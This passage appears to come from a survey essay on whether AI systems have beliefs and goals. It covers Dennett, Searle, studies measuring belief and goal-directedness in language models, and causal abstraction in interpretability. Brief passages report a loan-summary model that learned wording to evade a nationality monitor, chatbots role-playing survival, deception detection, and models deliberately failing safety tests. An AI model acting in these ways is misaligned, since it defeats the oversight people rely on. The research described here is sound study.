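This criterion is easy to meet. A year's log of our heating program's signals is far longer than the statement that it turns on the heat when it thinks the room is cold, so the thermostat's beliefs count as a real pattern. But the rule "on below 69, off above 71" is just as short and doesn't involve belief. By List's standard, the evidence for an agent is strongest when no other explanation will work, so it is much stronger for the chess player than for the thermostat.

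Two observers might interpret the same woman, Ella, differently. Each predicts her well and treats some of her actions as noise, but they occasionally disagree about something important that she will do. Dennett accepted the odd consequence that, if neither has the better record over time, there is no deeper fact about which beliefs are really hers. The philosopher Jerry Fodor would have looked for the answer in her brain, where he expected to find beliefs as separate structures. Millhouse (2021) proposes a test that falls between these positions, based on how hard it is to translate the system's physical states into the pattern. If the system really has the pattern, a short program should be able to do the translation.

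### Searle's objection

The philosopher John Searle objected to this approach in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), using McCarthy's thermostat as his example. He argued that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats do not, so a theory that attributes beliefs to both has failed to explain what a mind is.

*Intentionality* (Dennett and Haugeland, 1987) defines intentionality as "aboutness". A belief can be about icebergs, for example, but an iceberg is not about anything. Searle later distinguished three cases. A thirsty person has a real desire for water. The written sentence "I am thirsty" is about thirst only because people use it that way. A lawn is "thirsty" only as a figure of speech. Searle compared a computer's symbols to the written sentence and its supposed beliefs to the lawn's thirst, since he thought both exist only relative to an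 observer.

In his best-known argument, Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese in a room with a rule book. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules for matching shapes and sends back answers that a native speaker might have written. He understands none of it. Searle concludes that a computer can't understand Chinese merely by running a program, because it does only what the man does.

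Defenders of machine understanding replied that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole room might understand. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do everything in his head, and still not understand a word. This refutes the reply only if nothing in his head can understand Chinese unless he does, which his opponents deny. Another reply puts the program in a robot, so that things in the world cause its symbols. Searle said that signals from a camera would just be more symbols. But the "too cold" state of McCarthy's thermostat depends on the temperature of an actual room, not on how anyone interprets that state. This is a reason to doubt that the observer always determines what a machine's states are about, though it doesn't show that the thermostat understands anything.

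Dennett gave a more radical reply, that human mental states have no original meaning either. He argued that natural selection designed our brains for certain jobs, and that we can say what our mental states are about only by reference to those jobs, much as we do with a machine.

Searle also claimed that with enough freedom of interpretation, one could describe the molecules in a wall as running a word processor. Compression gives a good answer to this, because that reading would need a separate translation for every moment. The full translation would be as long as a record of the events themselves, and it would not predict what the wall does next. The intentional stance does depend on an observer in one respect, as Dennett wrote in 1971, because somebody has to be trying to predict. But whether the prediction succeeds does not depend on the observer. Searle's argument still leaves open the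 possibility that a system could be predictable in this way and have nothing that deserves to be called belief.

### Do language models have beliefs?

According to interpretationism, a system has certain beliefs and desires if ascribing them to it predicts its actions well enough. On this view, whether a machine believes or wants something is partly an empirical question. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman have applied interpretationism to chatbots, both together and each with another colleague.

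*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), by Lederman and the linguist Kyle Mahowald, raises a problem for the idea that a language model is like a library, whose words have meaning only because people wrote them. The problem is that models sometimes use new names for new things. For example, a model working on a spreadsheet might invent a name for an odd group of customers and use it consistently afterwards. No earlier author used the name for those customers, so its reference can't simply come from the training text. An easier explanation is that the model intended to refer to them. For an interpretationist, this is direct evidence that the model has beliefs, desires and intentions. Anyone who thinks interpretationism might be true should therefore become somewhat more confident that the model has them, but the argument won't persuade a reader who rules interpretationism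 out.

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask whether models represent the world internally and whether they are disposed to act in the right ways. A model might pass the first test but fail the second if its behaviour is too disorganised to count as pursuing anything. They also consider an argument that believing something requires being able to give it up when there is strong evidence against it. A model may seem unable to do this because its weights stop changing after training, but it can change its answer within a conversation when shown that it was wrong. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* therefore allows that a model might have temporary beliefs within a conversation, even if it has no lasting ones.

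Cappelen and Dever's *Going Whole Hog* (2025) is the most ambitious defence of mental description. McCarthy ascribed mental qualities one at a time, but Cappelen and Dever argue for all of them at once, because each supports the others. They start from what they call simple observations, such as that ChatGPT understands questions and answers them. They argue that anything that reliably gives correct answers on a topic knows things about it, and that anything that knows also believes. In their view, answering is also an action, and actions require intentions, which require goals. They conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, though they leave consciousness out of the book.

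They argue persuasively against one popular objection, that a language model is "just" autocomplete. This objection repeats the mistake MacKay found in "nothing but" claims. They also point out that a model's errors do not show that it lacks a mind, since children invent things and adults reason badly.

Cappelen and Dever's own argument is weaker at its first step, because "understands" is already a mental word and whether it applies is in dispute. They answer that we all start this way with other people, without examining neurons or settling a theory of mind. But with people we also know what usually accompanies a correct answer. The later steps have a similar problem. A pocket calculator reliably gives correct answers to a wide range of arithmetic questions, so by the same reasoning it knows arithmetic, has beliefs and pursues goals. We could avoid this conclusion by denying that a calculator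 really answers questions, but then we would need to know what really answering involves, and we can't learn that from observation alone. Currie, in *Why We Cannot Empathize With ChatGPT*, takes the opposite view, that ChatGPT lacks emotions and beliefs and desires of the typical human kind.

### Playing a part

Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London and Google DeepMind, proposed a middle course with Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023). They suggest using mental words for the character that a chatbot plays, without applying them literally to the network that produces the text. The network has learned to continue text written by all kinds of people, and the chatbot's opening instructions make one sort of speaker more likely than others.

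One example is a guessing game in which a user asks a chatbot to think of an object, then narrows it down with yes-or-no questions. A person who plays fairly picks an object at the start. If a chatbot reveals that its object was a mouse, and the user reruns the last step, it may reveal a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. In that case, the statement "it is thinking of a mouse" was false, although nothing in the original conversation showed this. The statement could be true of a chatbot that first wrote the object down in private notes.

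Rerunning a false answer also helps show why the chatbot gave it. A chatbot that gives a different wrong answer each time is making things up. If it keeps giving the same one, it may have learned something false, in which case the character is sincere, as a misinformed person is.

MacKay used an actor playing Macbeth to show that a convincing performance is no evidence of a second person on the stage. The comparison is less exact for a chatbot, because an actor has his own beliefs and wishes behind the part, and Shanahan and his colleagues see no reason to assume that the network does. Dennett could answer that if the character's goals predict what the system does, they are a real pattern, and there is no need to look for an actor. The difference is sometimes small in practice. Shanahan and his colleagues warn that a chatbot playing a character bent on survival may do as much harm as one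 that really wants to survive, if it can send emails or spend money.

The difference matters more to researchers who want to detect deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) note in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that many tests put a model in a fictional scenario that encourages lying. A model that lies there may intend to deceive someone, or it may have taken the scenario as an instruction to play a liar. They think it is unclear which, so such examples are poor tests of a detector.

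### Human-centred assumptions in research

Each side of this dispute accuses the other of treating machines too much like people. Sceptics object that we read minds into fluent text, while Cappelen and Dever object that we refuse to recognise a mind unless it performs well on tests made for humans. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) accepts both complaints, holding that human-centred assumptions are reflected in people's judgements about chatbots and in traditional theories of language and mind. If so, the everyday observations that Cappelen and Dever start from also need checking.

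In *Thinking Beyond the Anthropomorphic Paradigm Benefits LLM Research* (2025), Lujain Ibrahim and Myra Cheng examined how such assumptions affect research. They searched hundreds of thousands of papers and found that human-like terms were widespread and increasing in work on language models. They accept that the terms are often useful, but worry that researchers may overlook methods that have no human counterpart. For example, researchers might assume that a model has to reason in ordinary language because people seem to, or that exams written for people are the right way to evaluate it.

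This is a criticism of how researchers choose what to study, and it would hold even if some models do have beliefs. It also doesn't establish which terms to drop. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) suggests learning from animal researchers, who have had to decide when words such as "cognition" apply to bees, octopuses and even slime moulds.

### Why beliefs and goals are hard to separate

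A belief leads to an action only when combined with a goal. Someone could say that the heating program believes the room is too hot whenever the thermometer reads below 69 and too cold whenever it reads above 71, and that the program wants to make an uncomfortable room worse. This description predicts every signal correctly, but we reject it because we know the thermometer works and we know what the program is for.

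In general, different combinations of beliefs and wants can lead to the same choice. Suppose a program decides whether to send an engineer to inspect a valve. It might assign a 10% chance to the valve failing and count a failure as a loss of 90 points, or assign a 90% chance and count a failure as a loss of only 10. The expected loss is 9 points either way, so the program will send an engineer whenever doing so counts as a loss of less than 9 points. We can't tell from its choice whether it treats a failure as unlikely but serious or as likely but minor.

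We could offer it a ticket that pays one point if the valve fails. In the first case it should pay up to 0.1 points, in the second up to 0.9. But this works only if a point is worth the same to the program whether or not the valve fails, which is an assumption about what it wants. Without that assumption, no choice will settle the matter. Suppose that a system chooses the action a with the highest total

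Σ P(s) U(a, s)

where P(s) is the probability that it gives to situation s, and U(a, s) is the value it puts on doing a in that situation. Replace P(s) with any other probabilities Q(s), none of them zero, and replace U(a, s) with U(a, s) × P(s)/Q(s). Every total stays the same, and therefore so does every choice.

In practice, people escape this by assuming either the beliefs or the desires in advance. We assume that a stranger wants food and safety, and work out their beliefs from there. Dennett argued that if a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, we know which way it will go, because we can infer from evolution roughly what a mouse needs. He acknowledged that ascriptions of belief and desire depend on each other, and that only such needs, the regularities of behaviour and the assumption of good design constrain them. McCarthy likewise thought that beliefs and goals might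 have to be defined together.

A language model has no basic drive, such as hunger, that we can assume when working out what it believes. We know what its developers rewarded during training, but a system can learn to earn a reward without coming to want what the developers intended. We also can't safely work out its beliefs first by assuming its statements are sincere, because whether they are sincere depends on its goals. A model that tells a user something false may be mistaken or may want to mislead. Smith and colleagues add that the prompt can apparently change what a model believes, so a model that contradicts what it said elsewhere may be honest both times. They conclude that claims about a model's beliefs and goals are hard to establish at best, and that for current models there may be no single right answer.

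Smith and colleagues recommend changing the situation and watching what else changes, as one would with an animal. A dog that whines at the door and then only plays in the garden may be trying to fool its owner, or may have learned that whining opens doors. If it keeps whining at an owner who obviously doesn't believe it, the learned habit is the more likely explanation. They apply the same reasoning to a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded bias against certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of those nationalities in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have been hiding its reasons, or it may have picked up a habit of wording. Smith and colleagues guess that it was a habit, because the training task was so narrow, but they say this result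 alone isn't enough to tell.

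## How can one test whether such words fit a machine?

A belief usually affects more than one thing a person does. A doctor who thinks a patient probably has kidney disease will order a test, give a high probability when asked, and refuse a bet that the patient is well. A mental description is therefore a hypothesis about behaviour. We can test it by inferring a machine's belief from some of its answers and using that belief to predict the rest. If the predictions succeed, the description meets interpretationism's standard, though belief may require more than that.

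### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ran such a test on nine language models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. They used three kinds of case, with 500 of each. In the first, the model reads a patient's profile and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and judges whether a particular player is a werewolf. In the third, it reads about a survey experiment and judges whether one condition produced a higher average result than the other.

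The researchers ask the model 16 separate questions about each case. In three, the model estimates how likely the event is, once as a number, once on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and once by choosing among five ranges. The other 13 require a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these leaves the stakes unstated, and the other 12 specify them in one of three ways: a threshold (screen if the probability of disease is at least 33.3%), a comparison of errors (missing a sick patient is twice as bad as screening a healthy one), or a bet (gain two points if the patient is ill, lose one if not). Anyone who maximises expected value should treat these three examples as the same decision.

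Smolin and Wilder suppose that behind a model's answers on each case there is one hidden number z, between 0 and 1, which they read as its degree of belief that the event is true. For each yes-or-no question they assume that

logit Pr(act) = a + b · logit(z)

Pr(act) is the probability that the model answers yes. The logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p), so it is zero when p is 0.5, negative when p is lower and positive when p is higher. Each question has its own a and b, which stay the same for every case, and b must be positive.

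If a is 1.386, the natural logarithm of 4, and b is 2, the odds of acting are four times the square of the odds of z. At z = 0.5, the odds of z are 1, so the odds of acting are 4 and the model acts with probability 0.8. At z = 1/3, the odds of z are 1/2, so the odds of acting are 1 and the probability is 0.5. At z = 0.2, the odds of z are 1/4, so the odds of acting are also 1/4 and the probability is 0.2. The probability of acting passes 50% at a belief of one third, as the 33.3% instruction requires, but it rises gradually, reaching only 64% at z = 0.4. With b = 20 and the same turning point, the model would act more than 99% of the time at z = 0.4.

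The researchers estimated a and b from one set of cases and tested them on others. For each test case, they worked out z from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, or worked out z from the decisions and used it to predict the likelihood answers.

### Why the formula has to be simple

If the formula could take any form, a good fit would mean very little. We could write any pattern of 16 yes-or-no answers as the binary digits after the point in a number z, and let the rule for each question read off its own digit. This z would reproduce even the answers of a machine that tossed coins. Holding some answers back would expose the coin-tosser, because its other answers would not help predict them. But it would not expose a machine with regular habits that make no sense as a belief, such as one that recommends screening when it rates disease very unlikely or very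 likely, but never in between. Requiring b to be positive excludes that machine.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses decision theory to derive two conditions that a reported belief must meet if it is to explain an agent's actions. The conditions apply to a broad class of agents that maximise expected value only roughly. First, as the reported probability of an event rises, the agent's choices must shift toward actions that pay off better if the event is true. Second, the report must include all the information about the event that influences the choice. A model would fail the second condition if it gave two groups of patients the same 30% chance of disease but recommended a test for only one group, and more of that group turned out to be ill. Its decisions would have used information that its stated probability left out. In clinical tasks, Yamin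 and colleagues found that models left out such information, though the strongest models left out only a little.

The same paper also limits what an agent may value. If the value of an action could depend on every detail of a patient's record, we could explain any behaviour by saying that the agent wanted to do exactly that in exactly that case, and its beliefs would not matter.

Even the simple formula allows a version of the trade between beliefs and wants that leaves every choice unchanged. In the example above, doubling the odds behind every z and setting a to zero keeps all the predictions the same but moves the turning point from one third to one half. Smolin and Wilder rule this out by requiring the model's stated probability to equal z on average, so the scale of the belief depends on the model's own statements. If a model's turning point differs from the one in its instructions,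 the test can't show whether the model misreports its belief or misapplies the instruction.

### Strong and weak models

The researchers scored their predictions partly by how often they ranked a pair of cases correctly, for example by giving a higher chance of a "yes" to a patient the model chose to screen than to one it didn't. Guessing would score 0.5. For highly capable models, the predictions scored between about 0.8 and 0.95 and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. The results broadly followed the models' general ability, with much lower scores for weaker models. The chance of acting rose slowly and unevenly with z in the weak models, while in the strong ones it came closer to jumping from low to high at a threshold.

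Smolin and Wilder also tried adding a second hidden number and allowing more flexible curves, but neither detectably improved the predictions. For the best models, the reply to a single request for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive success of all the other answers combined.

Strong models also followed the stakes more closely. GPT-5.6 Terra's turning points were near the instructed ones, however the prompt expressed them. Weaker models often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to answer "yes" under an equivalent threshold. Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models still have degrees of belief but may not hold them as probabilities. They add that caution about bets need not be irrational, since it could reflect risk aversion.

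A harder test is to predict answers to a kind of question that played no part in fitting the formula. For this, the researchers used a version with the instructed threshold t built in:

logit Pr(act) = α + β · [logit(z) − logit(t)]

Here α and β are the same for every question. The researchers fitted the formula to two of the three ways of stating the stakes and predicted answers to the third. They then did the same with the three subjects, and finally predicted answers where both the subject and the way of stating the stakes were new. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked nearly all pairs correctly and still accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of the variation. For weaker models, the predictions were clearly worse than before. This is the study's best evidence for speaking of beliefs, because a formula fitted to questions about kidney patients and Werewolf players can only work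 for survey experiments if z and t play the same part there.

Small models can fail badly at this sort of decision, but they can also learn it. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested six small models on cases such as a student who has passed none of nine courses. If the penalty is 100 for unnecessary support and 1,000 for failing to help a student who drops out, the model should offer support whenever the chance of dropping out is at least 100/1,100, or 9.1%. The models often made decisions that contradicted the probability they had just given. That probability also changed when the penalties were added, although the evidence about the student was the same.

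The researchers then trained each model to keep the probability it had given before it saw the costs and to take the action that followed from that probability. They did not teach it the true outcomes. This training made the models much more coherent, and in many cases the improvement carried over to subjects and wordings that were not in the training. Developers can therefore make the word "belief" fit a system better, much as List proposed, without making its beliefs more accurate.

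### A belief that changes during reasoning

Because a language model picks each word partly by chance, it can reason differently about the same case each time before it answers. To measure this, Smolin and Wilder took 30 cases of each kind and had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five pieces of reasoning about each case. They then drew five probability estimates from each piece. About half of the variation in a model's estimates for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning still helped to predict answers that followed another, but usually not as well as answers that followed the same piece.

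The 30% in "the model thinks there is a 30% chance" may be an average over runs that settled on 20% and runs that settled on 40%. Attributing the belief to a particular run is often more accurate, and fits Goldstein and Levinstein's suggestion that a chatbot might have temporary beliefs within a conversation. Variation between runs doesn't count against calling it a belief, since people also reach different conclusions depending on which considerations occur to them first.

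Smolin and Wilder restrict their conclusions to single decisions about facts that are either true or false, which they call a very limited part of what people use language models for. They leave open whether a belief requires a particular kind of internal state, and warn against assuming that models form beliefs or respond to evidence as humans do. The scores may be too high for some weaker models, because the analysis left out every case in which any of the 16 answers was unreadable. This removed 37% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B.

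### Agent or device?

In these experiments, the prompt told the model what to aim for. To find out whether a system has a goal when nobody has announced one, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compared two explanations of how an object moves around a grid. A "device" reacts to whatever is in front of it and to its own last move. An "agent" heads for one of four coloured balloons by a shortest route, with some rate of error. If both explanations start with equal odds, Bayes' rule gives

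P(agent | moves) = P(moves | agent) / [P(moves | agent) + P(moves | device)]

Each probability on the right is an average over many possible agents or devices. This keeps the comparison fair, because an explanation that could fit almost any path assigns little probability to each one.

When the object went straight to the magenta balloon, its moves were about 940 times more probable under the agent explanation (e^−11.31) than under the device explanation (e^−18.16), so the probability of an agent was 0.999. An object that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away was also classified as an agent. One that ran in circles was classified as a device, by more than 100 million to 1. So was one that turned whenever it met a wall, although a person watching might say that it wanted to avoid walls.

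The method makes List's standard precise by counting evidence for an agent only to the extent that the device explanation does worse. It also explains why the thermostat is a borderline case. Orseau and colleagues point out that "if the room is below the set temperature, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the room near the set temperature", so neither description is clearly better. For a network that plays Go well by reacting to the board, the device description would be a vast list of weights, while the agent description is that it wants to win.

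The result depends heavily on which kinds of agent the observer considers. In one trial, the object headed for one balloon but turned toward another before reaching it. If agents could have only one goal, the device explanation was about a trillion times better. When the researchers allowed agents to switch goals occasionally, the agent explanation was better by an even larger factor for the same moves. The formula also cannot reject both explanations. It assigned a probability of 0.92 to an object that moved at random being a device, although neither explanation predicted its moves well.

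### How much does a goal help to predict?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proposed a score that they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It measures how much better we can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. To turn a goal into predictions, they consider every level of success at it, and for each level they assume the most random behaviour that would achieve it. For a single choice, this gives option d the probability

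P(d) = e^(βU(d)) / Σ e^(βU(d′))

where U(d) is the expected value of the option and the sum runs over all the options. The number β represents how reliably the system pursues the goal. At zero it chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always picks the best option. The score for a choice among n options is

MEG = max over β of the average of [ln P(d) − ln(1/n)]

with the average taken over the choices that the system actually makes.

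Suppose a mouse can see whether some cheese is to its left or its right, and goes toward it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese counts as +1 and missing it as −1. The β that best fits this behaviour is ln 2, which predicts a move toward the cheese with probability 0.8. The average logarithm of the predicted probabilities is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. Assigning each direction a probability of 0.5 gives ln 0.5, or −0.69, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for two options, and one that moved at random would score 0.

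A mouse that went away from the cheese 80% of the time would also score 0.19, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, since such consistent avoidance is not accidental either, and note that one could give these scores a minus sign. Without the sign, the torpedo with crossed wires, which avoids ships, would score as high as one that hits them.

Choosing which goal to test for is a more serious problem. Any system that always does the same thing in the same circumstances gets the highest possible score if its supposed goal is simply to do what it does, so MacDermott and colleagues warn against treating a language model's own output as its goal when scoring it. A system that strongly pursues something the observer hasn't thought to measure may also get a low score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the score as a measure of the evidence for a goal, and accept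 that a low score may only reflect a lack of evidence.

A missing goal causes trouble here, as it did for the cyberneticists. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, imagine the mouse in a grid with no cheese. Every path is then equally good, so a mouse scores 0 whether it searches hard for cheese or wanders about. MacDermott and colleagues intended this, and proved that a system always scores 0 for a goal it cannot affect. This makes sense for a measure of control, but Scheffler's prospector on the hill without gold would also score 0.

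### Ability and distraction

A low score can also mean that a system is pursuing a goal and is bad at it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, addressed this by comparing a model's performance with what its own abilities would allow:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure the blocks repeatedly, but each measurement was slightly wrong. Suppose random choices give a tower of 15 cm on average, and the model measures well enough to reach 17 cm. If it builds a tower of 16 cm, it scores 0.5, because 16 is halfway between the two. A model that measured badly could still score 1 if it built as tall a tower as its measuring ability allowed.

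To estimate these abilities, the researchers gave models each part of a task separately. All eight models took fewer measurements when finding the blocks' heights was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but then went on with only one measurement of each. These models date from early 2025 or earlier, so we can learn little about current ones from the scores. A low score also doesn't show what other goals a model is pursuing. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained it to keep its output short or to finish promptly, which would conflict with measuring carefully.

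Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for this kind of competing influence. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move around a grid to reach a goal square. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference, which suggests the model was responding to the task and not to a familiar layout. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the square every time. But without the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were toward the key.

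We could say that this model has a slight liking for keys, or that it falsely believes the key will be useful. Both descriptions predict the detour, so another run on the same grid would not tell us which is right. We could tell the model that the key does nothing and see whether it still takes the detour, though it might not believe us. Arghal and colleagues also recovered a rough map of the grid from the model's activations, and this map was broadly consistent with the model's moves. Tests that intervene inside the network could show whether the model actually uses such a map.

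### What a sceptic can still deny

Interpreting a machine as having beliefs and goals is evidence that it has a mind only to the extent that the interpretation is simple and predicts new behaviour well. Finding an interpretation that fits is no evidence by itself. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) proved, within a simple mathematical framework, that every system has at least one such interpretation, though it may be trivial, and usually has many.

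Even then, a sceptic can object that the observer has chosen the terms. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and conclude that a goal-directedness score describes how well a model fits a system, not an objective property of the system. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that agency in general also depends on arbitrary commitments, starting with where we draw an agent's boundary. These arguments defeat the idea of a single score that is correct from every point of view. They weaken a particular prediction less, because whether z predicts a model's bets is a matter of fact once someone has fixed the questions, the formula and the cases.

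An ordinary risk calculator gives the sceptic a better argument. Suppose a hospital has a formula that turns age, blood pressure and diabetes into a probability of kidney disease, and a program that compares the result with whatever threshold the user sets. The program would pass Smolin and Wilder's test on kidney patients almost perfectly, because all its answers depend on one number. Yet few people would say that it believes anything about the patient. A defender can reply that the language models passed on three unrelated subjects, with questions in ordinary English, and that nobody had written a formula for any of them. This is a real difference in range, but the test doesn't establish how much range a system needs before it counts as having beliefs. Smolin and Wilder grant that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs, and Searle would not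 accept any amount of successful prediction as sufficient.

People who rely on these systems may care less about which word describes them than about whether predictions will hold in new situations. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derived mathematical limits on how well an observer can predict an agent's actions in a new environment from its past behaviour, even assuming that an internal model of the world guides the agent. Arghal and colleagues add that a system with harmful goals might behave well, or deliberately fail a safety test, whenever that served those goals. Its past behaviour would then support the wrong description as strongly as the right one, until it met a situation in which the two descriptions implied different actions.

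## When is a simplified description true to the mechanism?

Any usable description of a complicated machine leaves things out. A description of a machine's beliefs omits nearly everything about its parts, and so does an engineer's statement that a thermostat compares two temperatures. In 1956 W. Ross Ashby, the builder of the homeostat, worked out when details can safely be left out.

Ashby called a machine "very large" if a particular observer, with particular instruments and time, could not record or calculate its behaviour in full. Size in this sense depends on how finely the observer looks. A family of five people is a system of five parts, or of roughly 10²⁸ atoms. Ashby advised observers of very large machines to give up trying to know everything about them and to seek knowledge that is partial but complete within itself. His example was multiplication. Someone who knows only that odd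 times odd is odd, and that every other combination is even, can always say whether a product is odd or even. Knowing only that 2 × 2 = 4, 2 × 4 = 8 and 4 × 4 = 16 is also partial, but it is not complete in this way, because it doesn't give the answer to 4 × 8.

### Merging the states of a machine

Let f be the rule that takes each state of a machine to the next one. Let h be a rule that sorts these states into fewer, merged states, and let g be the rule for getting from one merged state to the next. The simplification is a homomorphism if, for every state x,

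h(f(x)) = g(h(x))

A simplified description is true to the mechanism when we get the same result whether we let the machine take a step and then simplify, or simplify first and then take the step in the simple description.

Suppose a machine has four states and moves from 1 to 3, from 2 to 4, from 3 to 2 and from 4 to 1. If we group 1 and 2 as A, and 3 and 4 as B, both states in A lead to B and both states in B lead to A, so the simple description "A, then B, then A" is always correct. If 4 led to 3 instead of 1, the machine would move from B to A when it was in state 3, but stay in B when it was in state 4. An observer who could see only that the machine was in B could then no longer predict what came next.

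This observer needs to draw different distinctions. In the altered machine, states 1 and 4 both lead to 3, so merging them into a single state C gives a reliable cycle from C to 3 to 2 and back to C. Ashby thought that scientists do something similar when they discover a missing variable. A pendulum's angle alone does not determine where it will be a moment later, because it might be swinging either way, but its angle and velocity together do.

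The condition rules out descriptions that fail to predict, but it doesn't rule out useless ones. If we merge no states, the description is just the machine itself. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) remarks that any circuit counts as an interpretation of itself, although this is "not very useful". If we merge every state into one, we can report only that the machine persists. Ashby set his readers the exercise of deciding how far the Rock of Gibraltar is a model of the brain, and at this level of description it is a perfect model, because both persist.

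Observers can merge the same machine's states in different ways and reach conclusions that seem to conflict. One may find that the machine always ends up in a cycle, and another that it always comes to rest. Ashby held that both can be right, because each is describing a different simplification of the machine. He concluded that a very large machine has no single behaviour independent of what an observer chooses to distinguish.

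### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr argued in 1982 that different questions about a system need different levels of description. The computational level covers what the system works out and why that is the right thing to work out. The algorithmic level covers how it represents information and the steps it follows. The implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps.

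Different questions about a shop's cash register call for different levels of description. To explain why the bill is the same whatever order the goods are rung up in, we only need to know that the register adds, because the order of addition doesn't change the total. To explain why a mechanical register takes longer over some sums than others, we may need to know how it carries digits from one column to the next. To explain why it prints an 8 that looks like a 3, we need to examine the printer.

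Marr's levels explain why one machine can have several true descriptions, but they don't provide a way to check a claim at the algorithmic level. Two cash registers may produce identical bills but add in different ways. Nobody chose the steps a neural network follows, so anyone who claims it follows a particular algorithm needs evidence from inside the network.

### Changing a part and watching the result

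For a simplified description to be true to the mechanism, the network must use the patterns that match the algorithm's steps, not merely contain them. Millière and Buckner compare an unused pattern to the ripples from block letters thrown into a pond. With good enough instruments, someone could work out from the ripples which word the letters spelled, but the pond does nothing with the word. Researchers often train a second program, called a probe, to read some property of the input from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it.

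Researchers test whether an activation causes a network's behaviour by changing the activation and seeing what happens. On the interventionist account of causation, which Millière and Buckner apply to networks, X is a direct cause of Y if some possible change to X would change Y while everything else stayed fixed. Ashby's condition doesn't require causation. The lamps on a machine's control panel might satisfy it by lighting up in a perfectly regular order, without causing anything.

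Causal abstraction adds the requirement. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition as

τ(Run(L with change i)) = Run(H with change ω(i))

L is the detailed system, such as a network, and H is the simple model. The rule τ translates states of L into states of H, and ω translates changes to L into changes to H. If we change the network, run it and translate the result, we must get the same result as making the matching change in the simple model and running that. The equation has the same form as Ashby's, but it uses deliberate changes instead of the machine's own steps.

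Researchers usually test whether a simplified description is true to the mechanism by swapping part of one run into another, which they call an interchange intervention. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes it as replacing a value in the run on a "base" input with the value from a "source" input, then letting the run continue. Suppose that a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and someone claims that it first computes S = a + b. On the base input (1, 2, 3), the network should output 6. On the source input (4, 5, 6), S is 9. If the claim is right, copying the part of the activation that supposedly holds S from the source run into the base run should change the output from 6 to 9 + 3, or 12. If the output changes to 15 instead, that part probably held the sum of all three numbers.

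An output of 12 would not show whether the part holds a + b or b + c. If it held b + c, the swap would insert 11, and the network would add the base run's a, which is 1, and also output 12. A source input of (4, 5, 9) distinguishes the two, because the output is still 12 if the part holds a + b but 15 if it holds b + c. Researchers therefore run many swaps and report how often the network's output matches the simple model's. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, describes this score as a graded measure of faithfulness. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that the score compares only outputs, not the simple model's variables or how they are connected.

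### Finding the parts in a trained network

Psychologists have long used a task in which a subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs show the same relation, "same" or "different". Two diamonds match two smiling faces because the objects within each pair are the same, but two diamonds do not match a mixed pair of faces. Humans and chimpanzees can learn this task, but pigeons have not shown that they can, and some researchers argued that neural networks would never generalise in the right way. The obvious method is to compare the objects in the first pair, then those in the second, and then compare the two results.

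A network that contains the first of these steps is easy to build by hand. One neuron computes x₁ − x₂, another computes x₂ − x₁, and both replace negative values with zero. Both neurons are then at zero exactly when the inputs match, so together they represent "the first pair is the same". Trained networks are rarely arranged this simply. Geiger and colleagues recount that researchers who trained a network on this task could not find any set of neurons that corresponded to a step. The researchers did find the steps after rotating the activations, which means measuring combinations of neurons instead of single ones.

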